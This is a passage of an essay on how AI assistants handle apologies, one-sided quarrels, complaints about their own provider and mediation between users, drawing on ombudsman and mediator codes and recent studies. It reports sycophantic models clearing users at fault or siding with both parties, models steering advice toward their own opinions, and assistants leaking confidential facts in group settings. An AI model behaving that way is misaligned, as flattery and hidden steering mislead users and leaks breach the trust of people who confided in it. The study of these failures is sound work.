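Accepting blame can also restore trust whether or not the blame is deserved. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) showed 512 people a conversation with an AI doctor whose advice about fish oil conflicted with what they already knew. The AI doctor then blamed either its own inaccurate information or the user for providing too little. Trust recovered more when it blamed itself. When it blamed the user, warm and comforting words restored more trust than detailed advice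 did, so an operator who cared only about trust might train a model to comfort users while blaming them.

The way a chatbot speaks can soften the effect of its failures. In an experiment in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 students decided how many virtual coins to invest on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi, which was really a research assistant following a script. Tobi spoke to one group like a friend and called the other group "master". The researchers arranged the same losses for both groups in the fourth and sixth of seven rounds, but the students whose Tobi spoke like a friend kept investing more steadily.

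*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments with robots and reports that apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as failures accumulate, and that breaking a promise damages trust more than failing after a simpler response. Action can still help. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (LeMasurier et al., 2026) cites evidence that people trust a robot more if it attempts a repair, even an imperfect one, than if it does nothing.

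Users also notice errors when nobody apologises for them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool that had made one error, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. The decline is modest, so people may keep relying on a tool that often makes errors.

### When an AI should apologise

The results support a short rule that a developer could write: "Apologise only for something you did wrong. Say what you are changing, or say that your answer stays the same. Do not apologise for a correct answer just because the user is annoyed."

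Under this rule, the assistant can still be kind. If a user is upset about a cancelled flight, the assistant can say "That sounds exhausting" to show sympathy without accepting blame on the airline's behalf.

The rule depends on the model's ability to judge its own fault. A model that is confident in a wrong answer would refuse to apologise to a user who is right, and refusing might make it sound more convincing. A model should therefore recheck a disputed answer before defending it, and say so if it cannot settle the question. It can hold off apologising until it is clear whether it was wrong. Some users will probably think a model is rude if it apologises less often, but none of these experiments measured how people respond when an AI politely stands by a correct answer.

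Developers should judge an apology by what the AI does next. After a factual error, the AI should still give the corrected answer when the user returns to the subject ten messages later. After a harmful action, it should act differently when the same situation recurs. Forgiveness is a poor test because the harmed person owes the AI nothing and may have good reasons to stay wary. Higher trust ratings are also a poor test because a friendly manner can raise them while the AI keeps making the same mistakes.

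Acting on an apology is harder for an agent that retains nothing between sessions. Suppose it promises on Monday to ask before deleting anything, and on Tuesday a new session deletes a folder without asking. The user will reasonably regard this as a broken promise, even though the new session had no record of the promise. The operator should either carry such promises over between sessions or stop the agent from making them.

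## How should an AI respond when it hears only one side of a quarrel?

An AI can also hurt someone by agreeing with a user like the sister who is angry about her brother's borrowing. Organisational ombudsmen usually begin with one person's account too, so their codes are a good source of rules. The codes also help with the harder case of a user whose quarrel is with the AI's own maker.

### What an ombudsman does with one account

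The International Ombuds Association builds its standards on four principles. Independence means the ombudsman works outside the ordinary management structure, reports to the most senior leaders, and controls the office's staff and budget. Impartiality means the ombudsman neither gains nor loses from the outcome and advocates for nobody. Informality means visits are voluntary and off the record, and the ombudsman takes no part in disciplinary proceedings. Confidentiality means the ombudsman does not reveal who came or what they said, unless there is an imminent risk of serious harm or another narrow exception applies.

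Suppose an employee tells the ombudsman that her manager blocked her promotion out of spite. She could talk to the manager, ask how the panel made its decision, or file a formal grievance. Under the association's proposed revision of January 2026, the ombudsman considers how each option might affect her, other people and the organisation. This brings the absent manager's position into the conversation. The ombudsman may decline to approach the manager, even with the employee's permission. If several people bring similar complaints, the ombudsman can report the pattern to senior leaders without naming anyone.

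One account is enough to start with because none of this requires the ombudsman to decide whether the manager acted out of spite. A public ombudsman does decide such questions, and so needs to hear from both sides. Under the Venice Commission's principles, a public ombudsman has a legally enforceable right to see documents and enter buildings, and may demand written explanations from officials and set a deadline for their replies. The UK government's *Handling of Parliamentary Ombudsman Cases* tells departments that the Parliamentary Ombudsman has many of the powers of a court, including the power to call witnesses.

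The *UK Central Government Complaint Standards*, which the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman launched in October 2022, cover complaints that government departments handle themselves. They require a department to tell staff about a complaint against them as soon as possible. Both sides can give their views and respond to new information, and in complex cases they see the department's initial view before it becomes final. The final response must rest on established facts and compare what happened with what should have happened. The American Bar Association holds that, even after an inquiry, an ombudsman's review should not be the final decision on whether somebody broke a law or a policy.

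If the AI tells the sister that her brother is exploiting their mother, it makes a finding with none of these safeguards. It cannot call the brother or ask the mother whether the money was a gift. The AI is much better suited to the organisational ombudsman's job, which mainly requires listening and asking good questions.

### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the top-voted reply had found the writer at fault,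 but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them.

The Reddit readers had also heard only the writer's side, so a lack of information does not explain why the models' verdicts differed from theirs. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, and random guessing would also have cleared about half of these writers. We therefore cannot tell from the 51% figure whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly.

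*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gives better evidence of flattery. It compared seven models' independent judgements of conflicts with their judgements of the same conflicts when replying to the user. All seven changed their judgements significantly when replying, and they moved from blaming the user to clearing them more often than the reverse. They also became more likely to take no position. A model may therefore recognise that a user behaved badly and still not tell them.

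Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested more recent models by sending the same Reddit conflicts through each company's consumer app and its API, the connection that developers use. They measured whether a reply validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's description of events, and whether a model told both parties to the same conflict that they were in the right. The table combines these four measures.

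| Model | Sycophantic responses through the API | Sycophantic responses in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app, where most people use them, than through the API, possibly because companies add instructions to make their apps warmer, though the study could not identify the cause. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it sided with both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and only 43.0% in the app. A developer who tests a model only through the API may therefore misjudge what app users see.

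These percentages overstate the problem in one respect, because validating someone's feelings or softening a criticism is often ordinary kindness. Siding with both parties is harder to excuse. The companies have since released newer models, which may score differently.

### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a seven-point scale, between people who got the sycophantic AI and people who got the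 other one.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Users' willingness to make amends fell much less when they discussed their own conflicts, but those conversations are closer to ordinary use. The sycophantic AI also mentioned the other person less often and said less about their point of view. This may explain the drop, though the experiments did not test that directly.

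The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers had instructed the other AI to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore compare an AI that always agrees with one that always disapproves, and some of the gap may come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so in some of them people may have had good reason to be less willing to apologise.

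*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants more likely to blame the other person, or less likely to consider that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This study measured different things from Cheng and colleagues', so the two do not contradict each other, but it suggests that removing the flattery may do little unless the AI also presents the absent person's point of view.

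A three-week study of 1,364 people found other effects from longer use. Participants either discussed personal problems in 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. By the end, the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis links the lower satisfaction to how close the AI came to friends and family in making people feel understood. The difference in satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow.

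### Why people prefer the flattering model

Participants in both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Most people like to think of themselves as fair and decent, and the sycophantic AI let them keep thinking so. Many also mistook its agreement for an outside opinion. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as people used those words for the disapproving AI.

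Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Compared with people who chose another AI, they were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some of them may have wanted company more than advice, which is reasonable after a quarrel.

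The provider therefore benefits when a satisfied user comes back, though it doesn't gain from either side winning the quarrel. An ombudsman, by contrast, earns nothing extra when a visitor leaves feeling vindicated. If the provider also trains its models on users' ratings, the training may reward them for taking the user's side. This can happen without the provider intending it, and the sister has no way to notice it.

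### What the AI should say

Suppose the sister writes: "My brother has borrowed money from Mum again. He's a leech and she's too soft to say no. Help me write a message telling him exactly what I think." A flattering reply would agree that he is using their mother and add a few insults to the draft. A better reply might be:

"That sounds worrying, especially if it keeps happening. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell whether he is taking advantage of her. Do you know what he needed the money for, and whether your mum sees it as a loan or a gift? You could talk to her first, ask him for a repayment plan, or send him a message now. Here is a draft that says you are angry and sticks to what you know."

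In the reply, the AI says once that it has heard only one account, and names a particular judgement it cannot make as a result. A standard disclaimer at the end of every answer would achieve much less. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which labels warning that an AI was sycophantic changed how people saw it, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. If the rest of the reply takes the sister's side, she will probably remember that support more than the disclaimer.

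The questions matter more because they bring the brother into the conversation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model to do something similar. For each conflict, the model listed people the advice might affect and wrote several candidate replies. A second copy of the model then judged whether each reply was acceptable to each person, including the user. Training taught the model to prefer replies judged acceptable to all of them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had cleared 75.0% of the Reddit writers who were at fault, and this training cut that share to 34.1%. The other methods tested, including telling the model not to be sycophantic, left more of these errors.

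This method still simulates the brother from his sister's account alone, and the model may fill the gaps with stereotypes about younger brothers. In a conversation, the AI should therefore ask her what he would say before suggesting an explanation itself. If it does suggest one, it should present it as a possibility, such as "he may have lost his job", rather than claim without evidence that "he is obviously struggling".

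Sympathy needs careful wording because it can sound like a verdict. "That sounds worrying" describes the sister's situation, while "You deserve better from him" also judges her brother. Saying nothing about right and wrong is also risky. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained another model to be neutral and gave it a message from a man who had cheated on his girlfriend. It told him his feelings were valid and did not address the cheating, which he could easily have taken as approval.

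An AI can usually say more about what users admit doing than about what they accuse others of. The man who cheated has described his own conduct and has little reason to make it sound worse than it was. The sister's claim about her brother is weaker evidence, since she is angry with him and may not know why he borrowed the money. An AI can therefore tell the man that he betrayed his girlfriend's trust while reserving judgement about the brother. But some people blame themselves too much, especially after someone has controlled or abused them, so the AI may need to ask a question before judging even what a user admits.

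An AI can also steer the user through the way it sets out options. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on questions with no correct answer, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. All six could argue either side almost equally well when asked to, but when a user asked for advice on the same questions, they all shifted towards their own opinions, some much more than others. A list of options can hide this steering if the AI describes its favourite warmly and the others only briefly. The AI should include what the user originally asked for, mention a real drawback of each option, and state any recommendation openly so that the user can disagree with it.

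An ombudsman would not write the sister's message for her, because the standards forbid advocacy. That rule makes sense in a company where the employee and the manager may both need to trust the same office. But a general assistant is also a writing aid, and people have a right to ask for help making their case, so the AI should modify the rule. It can help the sister write a forceful message without adding accusations of its own or assuring her that hers are true. It can do the same for the brother if he asks.

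### When the user really has been wronged

Such balance can fail a user who is plainly in the right. Suppose the sister has bank statements showing that her brother used their mother's card eleven times, and their mother says she never gave him the card. Asking the sister to consider his feelings would be insulting, and it might persuade her to drop a complaint she ought to make. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classifies this as a kind of sycophancy called "False balance toward absent parties", where a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation.

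Ombudsmen have faced a version of this problem. Their association renamed its second principle from "neutrality" to "impartiality" because many practitioners thought the old word suggested passivity, when their job includes actively promoting a fair process (International Ombuds Association, 2020). An impartial ombudsman can tell an employee that the company skipped a required step in her grievance without taking sides, even though the facts favour her.

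An AI can apply the same idea by making its judgement conditional on what it has been told. It could tell the sister: "If he used her card without permission, that was wrong and may be a crime. Your mum can ask the bank to block the card today." The "if" makes the answer hardly any less useful to her, because she knows whether the condition is true. The AI can then concentrate on what she and her mother should do. If she uploads the statements, it can hedge less and say that they show eleven payments, though it still cannot tell from them who made the payments.

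Removing flattery can also make a model too harsh. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests, the model trained to consider other people cleared fewer writers who were at fault but blamed more who were not. Wrongly blaming users could do more damage than flattering them if they already doubt a fair complaint. Developers should therefore count both errors, and not treat every criticism of the user as a success. If the user describes abuse or coercion, the AI should put safety ahead of any attempt to see both sides.

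A developer could write the resulting rule like this: "When a user describes a dispute with someone who is absent, be kind about how the user feels, but judge the other person only as far as the facts allow. If the answer could change your advice, ask what the other person would say. If the user's account shows that anyone behaved badly, including the user, say so plainly."

If a user only wants to know how to get a deposit back from a landlord who has ignored four letters, the landlord's view is unlikely to change the next step, so an AI that asks about it wastes the user's time.

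### Complaints about the AI or its provider

Suppose an AI company charges a woman twice for her subscription, and its assistant wrongly tells her she can't get a refund. She asks the assistant whether the company has treated her fairly. The assistant again has only one person's account, but this time the absent party is the company that trained it and wrote its instructions.

An assistant in this position cannot be an independent ombudsman. The American Bar Association (2004) assesses independence partly by asking whether anyone under the ombudsman's review can limit the ombudsman's work, or retaliate by abolishing the office, removing the ombudsman or cutting the budget. An AI provider can do the equivalent of all of these to its own model. Routine training could also make the model more favourable to the company without anybody intending it.

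The Venice Commission's conditions for a public ombudsman make the gap clearer.

| Condition | Public ombudsman | AI handling a complaint about its provider |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Takes none from any authority | Follows the provider's |
| Removal | Only on limited grounds set by law | The provider can retrain or withdraw the model |
| Resources | An adequate budget that the law protects | The provider decides what the model may use |
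| Evidence | A legal right to documents and people | Only the conversation and what the provider connects |
| Replies | Can require officials to answer by a deadline | Cannot require anyone to answer |

The woman is also complaining about the assistant's own advice, so it would be judging itself. The ombudsman of ICANN (2012), the body that coordinates internet domain names, quotes the House of Lords in the Pinochet case of 1999: "a man may not be a judge in his own cause". The Lords set aside their earlier ruling in that case because one of the judges had links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the proceedings. Nobody had to show that the judge was biased. Similarly, a provider could train a scrupulously fair model and still have no way to reassure a customer who doubted its fairness.

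Companies also pay their organisational ombudsmen, and critics can reasonably question how independent such an office is. The profession has responded by building protections around the job. Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026) reports that the final draft requires the organisation to leave staffing and budget decisions to the ombudsman and forbids it to retaliate against the office or the people who use it. An organisational ombudsman also issues no verdict on the employer. A provider could copy some of these protections by paying an outside body to run a separate model, with access to the logs and instructions that the provider could not change. People at that body would still be accountable for the result.

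The draft also says that an organisation that adopts only some of the standards may not claim to follow them. A developer can borrow individual clauses for an AI, but it should not then call the product an ombudsman, because people would expect confidentiality and independence that the product doesn't have. For example, ombudsmen keep no permanent records that identify their visitors, while a provider may store conversations for months. The assistant should never describe a chat as off the record unless that is true.

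The assistant can still do a good deal for the woman, but it should first say whom it works for. The International Ombuds Association's existing standards require ombudsmen who hold another job to make clear when they are not acting as ombudsmen. An assistant has even more reason to be clear, because it is never an ombudsman. It might say, "The company you are complaining about makes me, so I'm not an independent judge of this. I can help you put the complaint together and show you where to send it."

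It should also make clear whether she has formally complained. Under the ombudsmen's standards, telling an ombudsman about a claim does not formally notify the organisation, and visitors who think it does could miss a deadline. The risk is greater with a chatbot that speaks in the company's name. Unless the assistant is connected to the provider's complaints system, it should tell her that nobody at the company will see the complaint until she sends it. If it is connected, it should give her a reference number and the date by which she can expect a reply.

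An AI may be most useful in helping to write the complaint. South Australia's energy and water ombudsman already uses AI for this, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. The system asks follow-up questions as somebody fills in the online form and suggests improvements where the complaint is unclear. The provider's assistant could likewise help the woman list the dates of both charges, attach the wrong advice it gave her, and say what she wants done. It should admit that the advice was wrong. It should not volunteer the company's likely defence while she is writing, but it should tell her if the terms she accepted contain a rule that affects her claim.

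The assistant's training and instructions may bias it towards the company, while sycophancy may lead it to agree that the company has cheated her. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out. As in the brother's case, the assistant should stick to what the records show, for example that the company took two payments on the same day. It should leave the question of whether this was a mistake or a deliberate practice to someone who can check the company's billing system.

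The provider must then supply a person who can do that. The British complaint standards ask organisations to use someone with no earlier involvement and no conflict of interest or, where this isn't possible, to show how they kept the process fair. Organisations must also tell people how to take a complaint further if they are unhappy with the answer. An AI provider could adopt both rules without waiting for a law. Its assistant should give the woman the contact details of any regulator, ombudsman or small claims court that could hear her case, even if she hasn't asked.

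The provider could also instruct the assistant to leave those details out. A provider can overrule an operator that wants to hide something from users, but no one in the chain of command ranks above the provider. Only a law, a regulator or a contract with an outside body could hold the provider to a rule against this.

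## How can an AI help users settle a dispute without deciding it?

Suppose the sister adds her brother to the conversation about their mother's money. The AI can now get both accounts, but its two users want different things from it. Mediators' codes explain how to help both people without deciding for them.

### Five duties

Five of the duties in the American *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) also make sense for an AI in a group chat, a shared workspace or an online marketplace.

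The first is self-determination, which requires "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". The parties choose who mediates, how the talks run, whether to stay and what to agree to. If one housemate adds an AI to the group chat, he has already made some of these choices for the other, so the AI should ask the other housemate whether he agrees to this before it starts. Mediators cannot guarantee that a choice is well informed, but where appropriate they should tell the parties about the importance of consulting other professionals.

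The duty of impartiality requires mediators to avoid even looking partial, and to withdraw if they cannot treat the parties alike. The standards warn against favouring someone because of their "performance at a mediation". This is a particular risk for an AI, which has little to judge people by except their writing. In a dispute between housemates, one may send three tidy paragraphs and a spreadsheet while the other types "not fair". The AI can ask the second housemate the questions that the first has already answered.

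The duty to disclose conflicts of interest is hardest to meet in a marketplace. A company that takes a commission from sellers may lose money on every refund, and its AI should tell the buyer so. If the company would have to pay the refund itself, its AI is in the same position as the landlord's app and should not mediate.

A competent mediator can meet the parties' reasonable expectations, and anyone who offers to mediate creates such expectations. Mediators who find that they lack the competence to handle a dispute must tell the parties, then get help or withdraw. They must also keep everything they learn in the mediation confidential, unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure.

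| Duty | Group chat | Shared workspace | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Ask everyone before starting | Mention other routes, such as a manager or an ombudsman | Say that either side can refuse and still use the ordinary claims process |
| Impartiality | Draw out the person who writes less | Give no extra weight to a senior person's account | Treat a regular seller and a first-time buyer alike |
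| Conflicts of interest | Disclose any earlier advice to one of them, with that person's permission | Say that the employer controls the AI | Disclose the company's financial stake |
| Competence | Admit that it cannot tell who is typing | Say which meetings and records it has not seen | Say that it cannot inspect the goods |
| Confidentiality | Remind people that everyone can read the chat | Say who can retrieve private messages | Keep each side's limit on price from the other |

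Dispute resolution bodies have begun to write guidance on AI, mostly for human mediators who use it as a tool. The Virginia courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, dated July 2026, asks mediators to disclose their use of the technology, get everyone's informed consent and let parties opt out. It also warns them not to assume that the output is neutral. UMass Amherst (2026) describes similar guidance from two online dispute resolution organisations, under which practitioners remain responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. When an AI mediates alone in a group chat, there is no practitioner, so the operator has to take that responsibility.

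People may also want a ruling instead of mediation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggests settling a friendly debate with "an impartial referee". A ruling is fine for a bet about a film, but if the housemates write "settle this for us", the AI should ask whether they want its verdict or help in agreeing. Under the Model Standards, a mediator must explain the change and get the parties' consent before taking on a second role in the same dispute.

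### Private information

Human mediators often speak to each party alone, in a caucus. A party may then admit things she would not say in front of the other side, for example that she is moving out in March and mainly wants the argument to stop. The mediator must not pass this on "directly or indirectly" without her consent.

An AI could easily break the second half of that rule. Suppose the housemate who works from home tells the AI privately that she would pay up to 65% of the heating bill. If the AI then suggests a 65/35 split in the group chat, it reveals her limit without quoting her. Calling 65% "realistic" when the other housemate asks her to pay that much would do nearly as much damage.

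Tests of AI assistants suggest such leaks would be common. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave models background notes about a worker, including sensitive facts such as a health condition, then had them answer a colleague's question on the worker's behalf. Even with a note saying who should not learn the sensitive facts, GPT-5.5 revealed them in 26.7% of group chats and 14.2% of equivalent one-to-one conversations. Without the note, it revealed them in 49% of group chats. A strict privacy instruction cut this to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%.

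The stronger models often leaked a fact even though, when asked separately, they could identify who was in the chat and whether sharing the fact was appropriate. Giving a model the mediators' rule may therefore not be enough to prevent leaks.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to a mediator's, in which several users share one system. It uses 265 workplace tasks that a system could complete without revealing anything private. For example, to schedule a meeting, the system might need to know that someone is busy at ten, but not that she is seeing a doctor. The table shows how two recent models did when one agent held everybody's information, and when each user had a separate agent that had to ask the others. A private or irrelevant fact counts as passed on if the system included it in any of three attempts.

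| Model and arrangement | Facts wrongly passed on | Necessary facts gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, one agent | 40.3% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, separate agents | 11.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent | 19.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, separate agents | 11.9% | 69.4% |

Separate agents kept more secrets but also missed more of the information they needed. A mediator faces the same trade-off, because finding a deal that suits both sides requires someone to know what each side wants.

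The kind of secret also mattered. In the single-agent arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed. Secrets in a dispute are mostly of the second kind, such as a party's lowest price or the reason for a deadline. Gupta and colleagues tested only cooperative users with shared goals, whereas people in a dispute may try to get the other side's secrets out of the AI.

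An AI's memory can also expose what one party tells it in confidence. When Gupta and colleagues gave separate agents a mixture of private and shared memory, the agents leaked less in their messages to one another, but much more information ended up where the wrong users' agents could read it. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, which covers a version of Claude for workplace channels, notes from public channels are available across the whole workspace. Each private channel has its own store, but anyone in the channel can read and change its contents. Two colleagues could therefore reasonably discuss a quarrel in a private channel, but neither could tell the AI anything there that the other couldn't read.

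They should also ask what happens if the channel later becomes public. In that version of the documentation, new sessions stop reading the notes from the private period. In another version, Anthropic states that Claude keeps reading and adding to a channel's notes after the channel becomes public.

One-to-one messages are more private, but the employer may still have access. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* explains that authorised staff at a company or university can retrieve messages even from chats that a user has locked with a PIN. Anthropic also lets enterprise customers retrieve chat data and files. According to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*, the main account holder at an organisation can also request exports that may contain users' conversations. Employers have legitimate uses for this access, including audits and lawsuits, but it prevents an AI at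 work from promising the confidentiality that a human mediator promises. Before an employee confides in it about her manager, the AI should say, "I won't repeat this to your manager, but your employer may be able to retrieve what you write here."

The simplest protection is to hold no private sessions and keep personal memory out of the shared conversation, so that the AI has no private information to leak. OpenAI's group chats worked this way, neither using anyone's personal memory nor creating new memories, until the company began closing the feature in July 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). But without a private session, the housemate may never admit that she would pay more than half.

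If private sessions seem worth the risk, the operator can run a separate session for each person and pass on only sentences that the person has approved. The AI might ask one of them, "May I tell him that you would consider paying more than half, without giving a figure?" She can judge that sentence more easily than a general request to share "relevant information". Mediators can also test a specific deal by putting the same proposal to each side, taking their answers in private, and announcing the answers only if both are yes. An AI could do this too, provided that it does not simply propose the limit one side has confided.

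### An experiment with AI mediators

Hale and Gratch (2026) compared AI mediators with untrained human ones in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. The buyer, who wanted it for a sick nephew, believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing and refused a refund. Each had posted a negative review of the other.

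The two sides could negotiate over the refund, both reviews, and apologies. They took turns writing messages, and after eight messages either could propose a final deal or walk away. OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer, so that the disputes would be heated enough to need mediation. Some sellers had no mediator, some had one of 50 people recruited online, and some had an AI mediator made from two models. After each message, GPT-5 mini scored whether to step in on a scale of one to ten, and if the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote to both sides. The human and AI mediators worked from nearly the same short instructions.

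| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | None |

The differences in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI stepped in to 0.18 afterwards, on a scale from zero to one. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. Mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. To check, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes, and found no significant fall at those points.

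Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions. Its scores for anger agreed moderately well with people's ratings of a sample of messages (correlation 0.58), but its scores for sadness and fear barely did (0.10 and 0.03). The measure of negative emotion combined all three, so the result is most believable as a fall in anger.

The evidence that the AI helped people find better deals is weaker. Its advantage over the human mediators in the two sides' combined points grew as the dispute offered more room for trade, but this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). It was significant for the sellers' own points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyers'.

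These results may not carry over to a quarrel between two people. A language model played the buyer, and a real buyer might be more stubborn or more easily hurt. The human mediators had no training, and some of their suggestions were vague, such as telling both sides they would "have to make some compromises". A professional would probably have done better. The mediators worked only in text and could see how much each side cared about each issue, which mediators are not ordinarily told. The sellers learned in a debriefing afterwards which of the other participants had been AI systems. People who know from the start that the mediator is a machine may respond differently.

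### Finding a trade

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues. The AI buyer always had the same weights, averaged from those of earlier human buyers.

| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Seller who cares most about the buyer's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 10 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 70 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 10 |
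| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 | 10 |

The third set of weights is an invented example. Hale and Gratch measured the room for trade, or "integrative potential", as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' weights:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here b is the buyer's list of weights and s is the seller's. The dot product b · s is the sum, over all issues, of the buyer's weight times the seller's weight. The length of each list, |b| or |s|, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The measure is zero when both sides weight the issues in the same proportions, and one when each cares only about issues that don't matter to the other.

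For the average seller, b · s is 3,089 and the vector lengths are 62.2 and 53.9. This gives a cosine similarity of about 0.92 and an integrative potential of about 0.08. Both sides care most about the refund, so one side's gain there is largely the other's loss. For the seller who cares most about the review, b · s is 1,840 and the lengths are 62.2 and 72.1. The similarity falls to about 0.41 and the integrative potential rises to about 0.59.

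In the second case, a mediator could propose that the seller give a full refund and the buyer take down the review. The seller would give up 10 points and gain 70, while the buyer would give up 14 and gain 57. If the seller also removes the other review and each apologises, the buyer gets 86 points (57 + 16 + 13) and the seller gets 80 (70 + 10). Replacing the full refund with a partial one, which counts as half, would lower the buyer's total to 57.5 and raise the seller's only to 85.

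A mediator who did not know the weights could look for this trade by asking questions. The AI might ask the seller, "If you could settle only one of these today, which would it be?" It could then ask the buyer what would make removing the review acceptable. The parties might answer more honestly in private, but the AI would then need the seller's permission before hinting to the buyer that the review mattered more than the money.

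The points leave out much of what mattered to the parties. Anyone who walked away scored zero and lost the chance of a bonus, yet 87 of the 164 disputes ended with someone walking away. In one of these, which had a human mediator, the seller had offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer had agreed. They were still arguing over the reviews and an apology when the seller said, "I don't negotiate with customers like this". On average, sellers had given an apology the fewest points of the four issues. People's priorities also shifted during the dispute, and the rankings they gave before and after correlated only moderately (0.58). An AI should therefore keep checking what the parties want during the talks, rather than hold them to what they first said.

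The trade also affects future customers, who may rely on the buyer's review. If the listing was misleading, removing the review hides this from them. A better proposal might be for the buyer to keep the review and add that the seller gave a refund, although this seller might not think that worth the money.

### When a suggestion becomes steering

The AI mediator suggested a trade after more than a third of the messages. Hale and Gratch think that language models may lean towards "evaluative" mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions. Proposing solutions can help people who are stuck, but it also lets the AI decide which solutions they think about. In one example, the AI noted that the seller wanted an apology and no refund, then asked whether both sides would consider a full refund on return of the jersey, or a partial refund with updated reviews. Both options gave the buyer money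 and left out the apology.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) limits what lawyers may say when they mediate. They must not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest, because the party may think the mediator is protecting them as their own lawyer would. They may still give truthful information that makes the answer obvious. They also must not say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" if they know it is false. The other side's lawyer might be allowed a similar bluff, because people expect an opponent to exaggerate but tend to believe a mediator.

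An AI that presents itself as neutral invites the same trust as a human mediator, so it should follow the same rules on honesty. For example, it can tell a buyer, "The seller says this is a final offer", but it must not add that the offer sounds final if the seller has privately told it otherwise.

The ban on "best interest" is more debatable. Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, objects that a mediator's purpose is to help both sides do better than they would in court. She also doubts that the ban achieves much if a mediator may predict the court's decision and let the party draw the obvious conclusion. Her criticism also applies to AI, because a model could avoid saying "you should accept" and still lead someone to a deal through the facts it chooses to mention.

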